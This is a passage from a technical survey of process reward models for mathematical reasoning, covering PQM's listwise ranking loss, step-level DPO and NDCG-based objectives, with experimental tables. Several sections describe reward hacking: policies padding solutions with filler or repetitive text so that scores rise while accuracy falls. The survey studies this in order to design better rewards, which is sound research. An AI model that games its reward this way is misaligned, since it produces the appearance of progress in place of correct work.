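The formula fills the ranking from the top. Suppose three steps have scores of 2, 1 and 0. The best step takes first place with probability 0.67, and the next best then beats the last with probability 0.73, so the whole order has a probability of 0.49. The loss is the negative logarithm of this number. With only two items, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. (NDCG also evaluates a whole list, but it is a metric rather than a probability model.)

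Adding the same amount to every score changes neither the pairwise nor the listwise loss. A ranking therefore can't show whether the best step is any good, because one step is ranked first even when all of them are wrong.

### The order that correct and wrong steps should follow

Li and Li (2024), in *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings*, apply a listwise loss to the steps of a single solution. Their Process Q-value Model (PQM) gives each step a score that should match the log-odds of success after it:

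Q_t = log [V_t / (1 − V_t)]

V_t is the chance that an ideal policy reaches the right answer after step t. Converting these values to log-odds keeps their order. For example, 0.1 becomes −2.2, 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.7 becomes 0.85.

Nobody knows the ideal policy's values, so Li and Li derive their order from correctness labels. They assume that after a correct partial solution, the ideal policy is much more likely to write a correct next step than a wrong one. They also assume that it reaches the right answer more often from a correct partial solution than from a wrong one. The argument then has four parts:

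1. The value after a correct step is an average over what comes next, which may be correct or wrong. Correct continuations have the higher value, so a later correct step has a higher value than an earlier one.
2. The value after a wrong step is also an average, over continuations that recover and continuations that don't. Solutions that stay wrong have the lower value, so a later wrong step has a lower value than an earlier one.
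3. The prompt's value averages over correct and wrong first steps, so it lies between them.
4. The prompt's value lies much closer to that of a correct first step, because the ideal policy usually takes one. A mistake therefore causes a much larger change than a correct step.

The predicted order is

last wrong step < … < first wrong step ≪ prompt < first correct step < … < last correct step

The values in the pens example fit this order, with 0 and 0.1 for the two wrong steps, 0.5 for the prompt, and 0.6 and 0.7 for the correct steps. The same averaging explains why the value drops so much at step 3. If the value is 0.85 after "8 + 5 = 13" and 0.1 after "8 + 5 = 12", then a value of 0.7 before the addition means that the policy adds correctly 80% of the time. The correct sum raises the value by 0.15, and the mistake lowers it by 0.6.

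Ordinary classification is a limiting case of this theory. If correct steps always led to more correct steps, and wrong steps to more wrong ones, every value would be 1 or 0, and a PRM would only need to predict the labels.

The proof treats all correct partial solutions of the same length as having the same value. In practice, a correct step can begin an approach that the policy can't finish, which lowers the value. A filler line leaves the value unchanged, but the predicted order ranks it above the previous step.

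### A loss with a margin

The standard Plackett–Luce loss does not require a large gap between correct and wrong steps. Li and Li therefore add a margin, ζ:

loss = −(1/|C|) Σ_t log [exp(Q_{c_t}) / (Σ_{q≤t} exp(Q_{c_q}) + Σ_w exp(Q_w + ζ))]

C is the set of correct steps, c_t is the t-th of them, and w runs over the wrong steps. The prompt counts as c_0, with its score fixed at 0. Each term compares a correct step with the prompt, the earlier correct steps and all the wrong steps. No term compares the wrong steps with each other.

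For the pens response, the loss has one term for the prompt and one for each of the two correct steps. If the wrong steps score −2.2 and −5, the prompt's term without a margin is −log 0.89, so the loss is already small. A margin of 4 multiplies the weight of each wrong step by e⁴, or about 55, and the term becomes −log 0.13. Training then keeps lowering the wrong steps' scores.

Fixing the prompt's score at 0 gives all solutions to one problem a common reference point, which best-of-n needs. But easy and hard problems get the same reference point, so a score of 0 doesn't always mean a 50% chance of success.

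### What the experiments found

Li and Li trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels. They tested it with best-of-n selection on MATH500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH dataset, and GSM-Plus, a set of altered grade-school problems. They scored each solution by its lowest-scoring step. The table shows accuracy with 128 candidate solutions per problem.

| Test and source of solutions | Outcome model (%) | Classification (%) | PQM, margin 2 (%) | PQM, margin 4 (%) |
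|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 38.2 | 42.0 | 41.2 | 44.6 |
| MATH500, MuggleMath-13B | 28.2 | 37.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 |
| MATH500, Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 43.2 | 39.8 | 51.4 | 47.8 |
| GSM-Plus, MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 58.3 | 61.7 | 66.0 | 65.2 |
| GSM-Plus, MuggleMath-13B | 54.5 | 62.2 | 65.6 | 65.5 |
| GSM-Plus, Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 71.1 | 70.8 | 72.3 | 72.0 |

PQM's headline result is 51.4% on Llama's MATH500 solutions, against 39.8% for classification. This 11.6-point gain is much larger than the others, and it uses a margin with which PQM did worse than classification on the other two sets of MATH500 solutions. With a margin of 4, PQM beat classification in all six rows, by 1.2 to 8.0 points.

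The classification model also did unusually badly on Llama's solutions. Its accuracy fell from 43.6% with 8 candidates to 39.8% with 128, compared with 37.4% for a single Llama solution. More candidates gave it more chances to pick a convincing wrong solution. Over the same range, PQM with a margin of 2 rose from 47.6% to 51.4%.

The starting model mattered at least as much as the loss. When Li and Li trained six different models with a margin of 4, accuracy on Llama's solutions ranged from 39.4% to 55.0%.

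PQM also guided beam search, in which the policy proposes several continuations and extends only the highest-scoring ones. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved 17.2% of MATH500 alone, 26.4% with the classification model and 31.6% with PQM.

### Which parts of the loss helped?

Li and Li tested variants of the loss on slightly less training data. These are again MATH500 results with 128 candidates.

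| Loss | MetaMath solutions (%) | MuggleMath solutions (%) | Llama solutions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin 4 | 44.6 | 37.4 | 48.2 |
| No margin | 36.4 | 28.0 | 46.6 |
| Margin 16 | 39.2 | 35.0 | 39.0 |
| Margin 4, wrong steps also ranked | 40.2 | 34.8 | 46.0 |
| Margin 4, only the first wrong step | 40.8 | 38.6 | 49.8 |

Without the margin, accuracy on the MetaMath and MuggleMath solutions fell below the classification results in the main experiment. Much of PQM's benefit therefore seems to come from separating correct steps from wrong ones, which is also the aim of classification. But a margin of 16 was too large, probably because it outweighed the order among correct steps.

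Ranking the wrong steps against each other lowered accuracy for all three sets of solutions. Li and Li attribute this to noisy labels, because Math-Shepherd marks every step after the first error as wrong without checking it. Using only the first wrong step gave mixed results, so the labels on later steps seem to add little.

The published formula suggests another explanation. The theorem ranks later wrong steps below earlier ones, but the formula's extra term rewards the model for scoring each later wrong step higher. If the code follows the formula, this experiment trained the model on the reverse of the predicted order, so it can't show whether the predicted order would help.

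### Does the order hold in real solutions?

Li and Li checked the theory on 256 solutions of more than six steps, half of them correct. They used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct in place of the ideal policy and sampled 32 completions after each step. The average success rate rose along the correct steps and generally fell along the wrong ones. It was mostly above 0.5 after correct steps and below 0.15 after wrong ones, which supports the large gap between the two.

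Averages over many solutions can rise even if individual correct steps often lower the value. The check also used only statistics from after the fifth step, because the model that labelled the steps was more likely to recover from earlier errors and so give misleading labels. The check therefore provides little evidence about solutions that correct an early mistake.

The trained PQM doesn't always follow the predicted order either. In one of the paper's examples, a seven-step solution reaches the right answer by correctly rejecting a false root. The last step should score highest but scores lowest, at −1.4, which is equivalent to a 20% chance of success. The fifth step scores 0.16, or 54%.

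Backtracking causes a more serious problem. In the earlier correction example, "Wait, 8 + 5 is 13" raised the value to 0.9. If this line were labeled "correct", the predicted order would still hold, since 0.9 is above 0.7. But Math-Shepherd labels it wrong, so PQM's loss pushes its score far below the prompt's.

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* makes the same objection to PQM. Its alternative predicts two probabilities for each step: α_t, that the step breaks a valid solution, and β_t, that it repairs a faulty one. The probability that the solution is valid after step t is

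p_t = p_{t−1}(1 − α_t) + (1 − p_{t−1})β_t

If p is 0.1 after the addition mistake, a correction with α = 0 and β = 0.9 raises it to 0.91. The step labels come from PRM800K, where labelling stops at the first error, so the model has to learn about repairs almost entirely from final answers. The paper reports better reinforcement learning results than those obtained with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, but its experiments don't include PQM.

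### Later tests of the ranking loss

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model*, retrained PRMs with three losses and tested them on Li and Li's sets of solutions. With a 7-billion-parameter PRM and 128 Llama solutions per MATH500 problem, accuracy was 41.2% for classification, 42.0% for squared error and 42.4% for PQM's loss with a margin of 4. Li and Li reported 47.8% for PQM's loss with the same margin, so its advantage over classification shrank from 8.0 points in their results to 1.2 in the retrained models. Differences in training may explain some of the drop. For example, Zhang, Gao and colleagues used a learning rate 15 times the one that Li and Li list for their ablations.

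The smaller advantage was still fairly consistent. Averaged over different numbers of candidates, PQM's loss beat classification in 17 of 18 combinations of scorer, test and solutions. It beat squared error, another pointwise loss, in only 11 of 18, including one of the six with the 7-billion-parameter scorer.

The main proposal of Zhang, Gao and colleagues is to read each solution in both directions. A second pass reverses the order of the steps, so that later steps can help to expose an earlier mistake. A small network then combines the scores:

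r_t = g_t × forward score + (1 − g_t) × backward score

The weight g_t tends to be low early in a solution, where the backward pass has more text to use, and high near the end.

In one example, the solution contains a wrong guess at the formula for a sequence, followed by an apparent proof by induction. The forward model scored the guess at 1.00, the backward model at 0.29, and the combined model at 0.31.

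Adding a backward pass helped more than adding a second forward model. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model and the classification loss, average accuracy on Llama's MATH500 solutions was 41.4% for one forward model, 43.6% for two forward models and 48.5% for the bidirectional model. The bidirectional model nearly doubles the computation, but scoring takes only about 5% longer if the passes run in parallel. It also needs the later steps, so it can't check steps the same way while the policy is still writing.

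The next table gives ProcessBench F1 scores for the 1.5-billion-parameter scorer.

| Problem set | Classification | Squared error | PQM loss | PQM loss, both directions | Classification, both directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 37.8 | 50.7 | 43.0 | 47.0 | 46.8 |
| MATH | 37.7 | 21.1 | 28.6 | 38.0 | 37.9 |
| OlympiadBench | 13.3 | 8.1 | 9.5 | 18.7 | 32.9 |
| Omni-MATH | 26.0 | 5.4 | 14.0 | 19.9 | 28.0 |

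With forward reading alone, the ranking loss beat classification only on GSM8K. Finding an error requires a cutoff score that separates correct steps from wrong ones, and a loss based on relative scores gives less guidance about where to set it.

*Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2025) reports another comparison, which used the same data and training procedure for every method. With 128 solutions per MATH500 problem, PQM scored higher than classification by 1.2 points with a 3-billion-parameter scorer and by 0.8 points with an 8-billion-parameter one. On GSM-Plus, PQM scored 1.3 points higher than classification with the smaller scorer and 1.7 points lower with the larger.

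### Can PQM train a policy?

A good best-of-n result doesn't show that a scorer is safe to train against, because a policy can learn to exploit its scores.

Zhang, Shan and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with different rewards. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, the policy scored 36.6% with PQM as its only reward, 36.9% with a classification PRM and 43.7% with answer checking. PQM scored below answer checking on every benchmark. During training with either PRM, rewards rose while accuracy fell, and the policy wrote long, repetitive responses.

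But this experiment doesn't show that the ranking loss caused the failure. The training credited each token with the sum of all later step scores, which encourages padding with any scorer that can give positive scores. PQM may add to the problem, since its loss ranks each new correct step above the earlier ones, even if the step is filler.

The researchers' own method, conditional reward modelling, averaged 48.5% without checking answers during policy training. It estimates h_t, the chance that step t is the first to go wrong, and gives the reward log(1 − h_t). This reward is never positive, so extra steps can't increase the total. To compare the losses fairly, a trainer would have to combine each model's scores in the same bounded way.

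### Comparing alternative next steps

Ranking the steps of one solution compares values at different points in that solution. A trainer can instead compare two possible next steps after the same text. Both steps start from the same value, so the difference between their values equals the difference between their advantages.

Step-DPO, which Lai and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses such pairs to train the policy directly. As *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) describes it, the trainer keeps the correct steps before the first error and pairs a correct next step, s^w, with the incorrect one, s^l. For the pens response, the shared text ends after step 2, and the pair is "8 + 5 = 13" and "8 + 5 = 12". The loss is

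−log σ(β log [π(s^w)/π_ref(s^w)] − β log [π(s^l)/π_ref(s^l)])

All the probabilities depend on the prompt and the shared steps. π_ref is a frozen reference model, so each log ratio has the same form as an implicit reward. The loss has no terms for steps 1 and 2, so it doesn't penalize them for the mistake, whereas a comparison of whole responses would include every step.

Someone or something must still judge the steps to form the pairs. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes methods that use stronger language models or search over possible continuations to do this. In the Step-DPO baseline of *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the labels come from a PRM based on eight completions per step, so errors in rollout labels can carry over into the pairs. Step-Controlled DPO generates mistakes at chosen steps instead of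 searching for them, according to *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026).

Li and Li point out that their predicted order also applies to these pairs. The wrong next step should rank far below the prompt, and the correct one should rank above all the shared steps. Step-DPO compares only the two alternatives. Li and Li suggest using the full order but don't test it.

A pair also doesn't record how much better one step is. Choosing 13 instead of 12 changes the value by 0.75, while choosing between two sound explanations might change it by 0.01, but both pairs have the same kind of label. *CPL* (2024) therefore adds advantage estimates to step-level DPO. *CPL* also argues that pairs built around the first error explore too few of the possible solutions. *Full-Step-DPO* extends training beyond that error by using rewards for every step.

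*GPO* (2025) proves that if advantages determine the preferences, step-level DPO has the same optimal policy as a form of reinforcement learning that weights each step by exp(A/β), where A is the step's advantage under the reference policy. With β = 0.5, the correct addition (A = +0.15) would get about 4.5 times the weight of the mistake (A = −0.6). Labels that record only which step was preferred aren't enough to recover this ratio.

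Preference training can also use more than two alternatives. *TPO* (2024) builds a tree of solutions and trains the policy on ranked lists from it, adjusting the step rewards so that training concentrates on steps that differ more. It applies a listwise loss directly to the policy, without first training a PRM to rank the steps.

DPO's loss depends on the difference between the log-probabilities of the correct and incorrect steps, so it can fall even when the correct step becomes less likely. Suppose training lowers the probability of "13" from 0.8 to 0.7 and that of "12" from 0.2 to 0.01. The loss falls, but the other 0.29 has moved to answers outside the pair. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports theoretical work showing that DPO lowers the probability of rejected responses faster than it raises that of preferred ones. The survey also notes that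 DPO can't use the policy's new samples to discover better responses outside its training pairs, so a fixed set of step comparisons can't correct mistakes that the policy starts making later.

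## Could NDCG over segments be used to train reasoning?

PQM's Plackett–Luce loss trains a model to produce a ranking. Normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) scores a ranking from 0 to 1, giving the most weight to the top places. Search engineers use it to compare lists of results. In reasoning, the ranked items would be the segments of a solution. Literature searches found no study that optimises NDCG over the segments of a single chain of thought, so this use remains a proposal. The nearest evidence comes from experiments that applied NDCG to whole responses and search results.

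### Gain, discount and normalisation

NDCG needs a grade for each item. Suppose a grader compares the four pens steps by advantage and gives step 2 a grade of 3, step 1 a 2, step 4 a 1 and step 3 a 0. (Steps 1 and 2 have equal advantages, so the grader prefers step 2 for its higher value.) A scorer, such as a PRM, then scores the steps, and sorting them by score gives the ranking. Le and Smola (2008), in *Direct Optimization of Ranking Measures*, define the three parts of the metric:

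- The gain of an item is 2^grade − 1, so the pens steps have gains of 3, 7, 0 and 1.
- The discount for a place in the ranking is 1/log₂(place + 1), which gives 1, 0.63, 0.5 and 0.43 for the first four places.
- Normalisation divides the total by the best total that any order could reach.

DCG = Σ gain × discount

NDCG = DCG / DCG of the ideal order

Without normalisation, a list with many good items would score higher than a list with few, no matter how well the scorer sorted them. The ideal order for the pens has a DCG of 7 × 1 + 3 × 0.63 + 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.43, or 9.39.

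| Steps, from first place to last | DCG | NDCG |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 4, 3 (ideal) | 9.39 | 1 |
| 2, 1, 3, 4 | 9.32 | 0.993 |
| 2, 3, 1, 4 | 8.93 | 0.951 |
| 1, 2, 4, 3 | 7.92 | 0.843 |
| 3, 4, 1, 2 (worst) | 5.15 | 0.548 |

Swapping the two correct steps lowers NDCG to 0.843, while putting the addition mistake in second place, above a correct step, lowers it only to 0.951. The first drop is larger because the exponential gain makes grade 3 worth 4 more than grade 2, but grade 2 only 3 more than grade 0, and because the discount factor falls fastest between the first two places. This weighting suits a search engine, whose users mostly look at the top results, but it suits reasoning less well because a single bad step can ruin a solution.

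NDCG also gives misleadingly high scores to bad rankings. The worst order of the steps in the pens example scores 0.548, and a random order averages 0.75. In a solution with 149 sound steps of grade 1 and one mistake of grade 0, a scorer that ranks the mistake first still gets 0.97.

### Ranking steps by suspicion

To test whether a scorer finds errors, the grader can reverse the grades. Step 3 gets a 1, the other steps get 0, and the scorer ranks the steps from most to least suspicious. With only one relevant item, the formula reduces to

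NDCG = 1/log₂(place of the mistake + 1)

The scorer gets 1 for ranking step 3 first, 0.63 for second, 0.5 for third and 0.43 for fourth, which is last. Last place among 150 steps gives 0.14, so in this version a scorer that misses the mistake in a long solution gets a low score.

NDCG is undefined for a flawless solution, because no step has any gain and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. The same happens in search when no result is relevant. Pobrotyn and Białobrzeski (2021) note in *NeuralNDCG* that the score for such a list can be set arbitrarily to 0 or 1, and they chose 1. With either value, a scorer that correctly rates every step as sound gets the same result as one that rates every step as likely wrong. ProcessBench avoids this problem by measuring accuracy on flawless solutions separately, and a test based on NDCG would need a similar second measure.

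### Testing, training or rewarding

A trainer could use NDCG to test a segment scorer, to train the scorer, or to reward the policy.

The simplest use of NDCG is to test a scorer against grades, from people or rollouts, that it did not see in training. NDCG depends only on the order of the scores, so it can compare a PRM that gives probabilities with one that gives log-odds. But, like the ranking losses, it doesn't change when all the scores shift by the same amount, so it can't detect a bad cutoff between correct and wrong steps.

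NDCG doesn't provide the gradient needed to train a scorer. That doesn't rule it out as a reward for a policy, because policy-gradient methods use the reward only as a multiplier. However, the reward has to rise when the reasoning improves, which is much harder to achieve with NDCG.

### Giving NDCG a gradient

Suppose the scorer gives step 1 a score of 0.6 and step 2 a score of 0.5, with step 4 much lower and step 3 lower still. NDCG is 0.843. Raising step 2's score to 0.59 leaves NDCG at 0.843, but raising it above 0.6 makes NDCG jump to 1. NDCG's gradient with respect to the scores is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. Three methods avoid this problem.

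LambdaRank compares items in pairs and weights each pair by how much swapping the two would change DCG:

weight = |gain_i − gain_j| × |discount_i − discount_j|

loss for the pair = −weight × log σ(s_i − s_j)

Here item i has the higher grade, and s is the score. When the pens steps are already in the right order, the weight is 1.48 for the pair of correct steps, 0.60 for step 1 and the mistake, and 0.07 for the discount calculation and the mistake. Of these three pairs, LambdaRank would therefore put the most weight on the order of the two correct steps. PQM's margin instead widens the gap between correct and wrong steps.

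ApproxNDCG keeps the formula for NDCG but replaces each item's place with a smooth estimate. An item's place is 1 plus the number of items that score higher, and ApproxNDCG replaces this count with a sum of sigmoids:

estimated place of j = 1 + Σ_{i≠j} σ(α(s_i − s_j))

With α = 10, the estimated places of steps 1 and 2 are 1.27 and 1.73, instead of exactly 1 and 2. Any rise in step 2's score now improves its estimated place and raises the approximate NDCG. A larger α brings the estimates closer to whole numbers but also flattens the curve between jumps.

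NeuralNDCG, which Pobrotyn and Białobrzeski introduced, smooths the sorting itself. It computes the weight of each item j at each place i:

weights for place i = softmax over j of [(n + 1 − 2i)s_j − Σ_k |s_j − s_k|] / τ

Here n is the number of items and τ controls the smoothness. At each place, exact sorting would give all the weight to one item. With τ = 0.1, first place in the example gives 73% of its weight to step 1 and 27% to step 2, so its gain is 0.73 × 3 + 0.27 × 7, or about 4.1, instead of 3. The weights at each place add up to 1, but the weights of one item across all places may not, so the method could count some gains more than once. Repeatedly rescaling the rows and columns of weights corrects this.

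Pobrotyn and Białobrzeski compared these methods on two sets of search data, using NDCG for the top five results (multiplied by 100). The table shows the best version of each method.

| Training loss | Web30K | Istella |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on the grades | 50.5 | 65.6 |
| ApproxNDCG | 49.1 | 63.1 |
| LambdaRank | 51.6 | 65.9 |
| NeuralNDCG | 51.6 | 66.0 |

NeuralNDCG roughly tied with LambdaRank and beat plain regression by about 1.1 points on one dataset and 0.4 on the other. The researchers had tuned its smoothness on the test data, which may have helped slightly. So even in search, where success is measured by NDCG, training on it directly brought only a small gain. Le and Smola mention a theoretical reason to expect this, which is that with enough data, predicting the grades accurately may be enough, because accurate predictions also sort the items correctly.

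### Ranking whole responses

Zhao, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Ordinal Preference Optimization*, used NeuralNDCG to train language models on conversation. Their method, OPO, starts with eight responses to each prompt and takes grades between 0 and 1 from an existing reward model. The score of a response is

s(y) = β log [π(y)/π_ref(y)]

This is the log ratio that DPO uses, so the policy itself is the scorer, and training it to rank responses better directly changes how likely it is to write each one.

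The researchers compared OPO with other losses on Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. The table shows the average win rate over the starting model on four conversation tests.

| Training loss | Responses used per prompt | Average win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, best response against worst | 2 | 67.38 |
| ApproxNDCG | 8 | 77.50 |
| DPO, all pairs | 8 | 78.25 |
| Plackett–Luce | 8 | 79.35 |
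| LambdaRank | 8 | 80.71 |
| OPO | 8 | 80.85 |

OPO's lead over LambdaRank is only 0.14 points, and the paper lists a single random seed. OPO came first on one of the four tests, AlpacaEval, where it led the next method by 0.85 points. AlpacaEval has 805 questions, so the standard error of a win rate is about 1.2 points. Using eight responses instead of two raised the average by at least 10 points under every loss, so the extra responses mattered far more than the choice of ranking loss.

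The results were similar with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. OPO led on three of the four tests by 0.4 to 0.7 points and came fifth of eight on the fourth.

Other experiments suggest that the details of NDCG contributed little. Replacing the exponential gain with the plain grade barely changed the results, though the two are close for grades between 0 and 1 (a grade of 0.5 has a gain of 0.41). Counting only the top four places lowered one win rate from 64.3% to 61.9%, about the same as training on fewer responses. Leaving out the rescaling step in NeuralNDCG lowered it to 57.3%.

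Zhao and colleagues also found that win rates tended to fall as NeuralNDCG came closer to true NDCG, and they give two possible reasons. A closer approximation has more flat regions, where the model learns nothing. It also enforces a strict order among good responses with nearly equal grades, which can make some of those responses less likely. Both reasons would apply to reasoning steps. Many steps in a sound solution have almost the same advantage, and rollouts are too noisy to establish the order of the rest.

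### When the answer is itself a ranking

NDCG works more naturally as a reward when the policy's task is to rank things. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *REARANK*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to sort search results. The model reads a query and 20 passages, reasons in writing, and ends with an order such as "[3] > [1] > [2]". People had already graded the passages for relevance, so a program could compute the NDCG of the model's top ten. The main part of the reward is

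(NDCG of the new order − NDCG of the starting order) / (best possible NDCG − NDCG of the starting order)

If the starting order scores 0.4, the new one 0.7 and the best possible one 0.8, the reward is 0.75. This part has a weight of 0.8, and correct formatting earns the remaining 0.2.

The researchers trained the model on about 12,000 lists, which they built from only 179 graded queries by sampling different passages. Its average NDCG (again multiplied by 100) rose from 65.5 to 72.0 on two web-search tests and from 15.0 to 17.7 on BRIGHT, a set of searches that require reasoning. Training the same model to copy ideal rankings raised the web-search score only to 66.7 and lowered the BRIGHT score to 14.7.

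These are good results for NDCG as a reward, but NDCG only replaces the usual 1 or 0 for the final answer with partial credit. GRPO still gives every token of the reasoning the same advantage. After the training, mathematics scores rose by about one point, from 11.9% to 12.9% on AIME 2024 and from 51.4% to 52.7% on AMC. This is weak evidence that practice at ranking improves reasoning more generally.

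The researchers also tried simpler rewards. On the web-search tests, the model scored 70.9 with plain NDCG, 71.5 with the starting order's NDCG subtracted, and 72.0 with the full formula. The gain from the subtraction is hard to explain, because all the responses in a GRPO group share one starting order. The subtraction therefore lowers the reward of every valid ranking by the same amount, which should cancel when GRPO subtracts the group mean. Unless invalid rankings account for it, the 0.6-point gain may just be variation between runs, and so may the further 0.5 points from the full formula.

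Even in search, raising NDCG can make the final ranking worse. *ReasonRank* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that sorts 100 passages in overlapping windows of 20, where the top ten in each window move on to the next. Suppose a window has two relevant passages. Placing them 1st and 11th gives an NDCG of 0.61 for the top ten, but the passage in 11th place drops out. Placing them 9th and 10th gives only 0.36, but both move on and can rise later. *ReasonRank* therefore also rewards the share of relevant passages in the top ten and similarity to a reference ranking.

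### Ranking explanations, then rewarding them

A policy can also be trained on the scores of a model that learned to rank, without using NDCG as the reward. Bailleux, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Explanation Quality Assessment as Ranking with Listwise Rewards*, using short explanations of why one sentence supports, contradicts or is neutral toward another. They trained scorers to rank five explanations for each example, tested the scorers with NDCG, and used the scores to train a policy with PPO. The policy writes one explanation at a time and receives that explanation's score as its reward.

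Their best training loss was ListNet, which turns both the grades and the scores into probabilities with a softmax and compares them using cross-entropy:

loss = −Σ_i P_grades(i) log P_scores(i)

| Scorer's training loss | NDCG for the top five | PPO steps to converge |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on the grades | 0.789 | Did not converge |
| Pairwise (RankNet) | 0.856 | 1,800 |
| ApproxNDCG | 0.874 | 1,400 |
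| ListNet | 0.912 | 1,000 |

The loss that approximates NDCG did not raise NDCG the most. NDCG can also be high when the ranking is weak. The regression scorer put only 62% of pairs in the right order, where guessing would get 50%, but its NDCG was 0.789.

Bailleux and colleagues argue that regression fails because it compresses the scores into a narrow range. In their example, the best explanation scores 0.51 and one about penguin migration scores 0.48, so PPO has almost no difference to learn from. But multiplying the scores would widen the range. Compression is a serious problem only when the noise in the scores is as large as the differences between them. The poor pairwise result suggests that this scorer also often ranked explanations in the wrong order.

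There are further reasons for caution. People wrote only the best of the five explanations, and fixed templates produced the other four, so a scorer could learn to recognise the templates. The paper also reports identical results for two models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, with every loss except ListNet. For RoBERTa with ListNet, it gives an NDCG of 0.996 in one place and 0.891 in another. At 0.891, ListNet's lead over ApproxNDCG would be less than 0.02. (The table above uses the DeBERTa figures.) The experiments rank complete explanations, and the paper leaves step-level signals to future work.

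### Why NDCG is a poor reward for a chain of thought

Suppose a trainer grades the steps of each solution, has a PRM rank them, and gives the policy the resulting NDCG as its reward. If the PRM ranks the steps of the wrong pens solution perfectly, that solution gets a reward of 1. A correct four-step solution with the same set of grades gets 0.843 if the PRM swaps its two best steps. The reward measures how well the PRM ranked the steps, so the policy could raise it by writing solutions that are easy to rank, such as ones with an obvious mistake.

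Using another source for the ranking doesn't fix this. If the steps are ranked by the policy's confidence, a solution with one sound step and one mistake can score 1 when the policy is less confident in the mistake. If they are ranked by order of appearance, the policy gets a higher reward for putting its best steps first, although later steps usually depend on earlier ones. Under either rule, a solution whose steps all have the same low but nonzero grade scores 1, because any order of equal grades is ideal.

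Normalisation causes this last problem because it removes the overall quality of the steps from the reward. Without normalisation, the reward would be DCG, which grows with the number of steps. Adding ten filler lines of grade 2 to the pens response would roughly double its DCG, from 9.4 to 19.5, under a perfect ranking. Summed step scores reward padding in the same way, and DCG's discount only slows the growth.

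NDCG also doesn't provide a separate advantage for each step. A trainer could split the score among the steps in proportion to their contributions to DCG, then subtract the average share so that some shares become negative.

| Step | Share of NDCG | Share minus average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 4 packs | 0.20 | −0.05 | +0.1 |
| 2. $8 | 0.75 | +0.50 | +0.1 |
| 3. 8 + 5 = 12 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.6 |
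| 4. $10.80 | 0.05 | −0.20 | −0.1 |

Step 1 gets a penalty despite being correct, and step 4 gets nearly as large a penalty as the mistake. In this example, the grades came from the advantages in the last column, but converting them to grades and ranks discarded their signs and sizes, which the policy update needs.

The grades also depend on what they are meant to measure. Grading by value instead of advantage would put step 4 last and the mistake third. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) make a similar point in *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* about whole responses, which people may rank differently for honesty and helpfulness. Their method, which doesn't use NDCG, mixes target distributions for each criterion instead of relying on a single ranking.

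Search results can be reordered without changing their content, but reasoning steps can't, because each step builds on the text before it. Moving a relevant passage to first place improves a list of search results, while moving "8 + 5 = 12" to last place only changes a table of scores. A step's grade also depends on earlier steps, as step 4 shows, so the policy can't choose each step independently.

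Finally, the number of segments varies between solutions, and the policy can change it. Suppose a PRM swaps steps 1 and 2 of the pens response in its ranking. Adding ten filler lines of grade 1, which the PRM correctly ranks between the sound steps and the mistake, raises NDCG from 0.843 to 0.883 without correcting anything. Pobrotyn and Białobrzeski handled unequal lists in training by padding them or keeping only some of the results, but keeping only some steps of a solution could remove the mistake. Counting only the top ten places causes a similar problem, because a mistake ranked 11th out of 150 would lower the score no more than one ranked last.

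### Ranking alternatives from the same point

Several of these obstacles disappear if the ranked items are different continuations of the same text. After "4 packs cost $8", the policy might write "8 + 5 = 13", "Let us continue carefully" or "8 + 5 = 12", with values of 0.85, 0.7 and 0.1. These segments don't depend on each other, the trainer can always sample the same number of them, and the solution will use only one. NDCG's emphasis on the top rank also makes more sense here, because a search over possible steps needs to find the best continuation.

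One could train a scorer on such lists with any of the losses above. OPO's loss could also train the policy directly if the log ratio for a segment replaced the one for a whole response. This would extend Step-DPO from two alternatives to several, much as TPO does.

The grades would still be noisy. With eight rollouts from each continuation, the filler line would appear better than the correct addition about 15% of the time and tie with it another 19% of the time. LambdaRank and NeuralNDCG would then put a large weight on an order that is often wrong. The ranking would still lack an absolute scale.

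When continuations start from the same point, a simpler method is also available. The tree version of SPO would give the three continuations signed advantages of +0.30, +0.15 and −0.45, without ranking them. An NDCG loss would have to do better than training on these advantages directly, and none of the experiments described here compares the two.

NDCG could also reward a judge instead of the policy that solves the problems. The judge would read a complete solution, reason about it, and list the steps from most to least suspicious, as REARANK's model does with passages. If it placed the first error second, it would get partial credit of 0.63 instead of nothing. It would need a separate reward for recognising a flawless solution. A trainer would have to convert the judge's ranking into signed rewards before using it to train a policy.

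## Do finer rewards beat a single reward for the final answer?

The simple alternative to all the methods described so far is to check the final answer and give every token the same credit. In tests on models of up to 14 billion parameters, those trained with finer rewards usually score a few points higher. But most of these tests don't count some of the extra computation that finer rewards require, and one of the best-documented large training runs used no step rewards.

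### Why DeepSeek dropped process reward models

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, with GRPO without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. The resulting model is called DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for the required format. Programs checked both, for example by running code against test cases.

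Training ran for 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 responses per question, for a total of about 5.3 million responses. The length limit was 32,768 tokens at first and later 65,536. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% with a majority vote over several answers. The model also learned to check its work and try other approaches, although nothing rewarded this directly.

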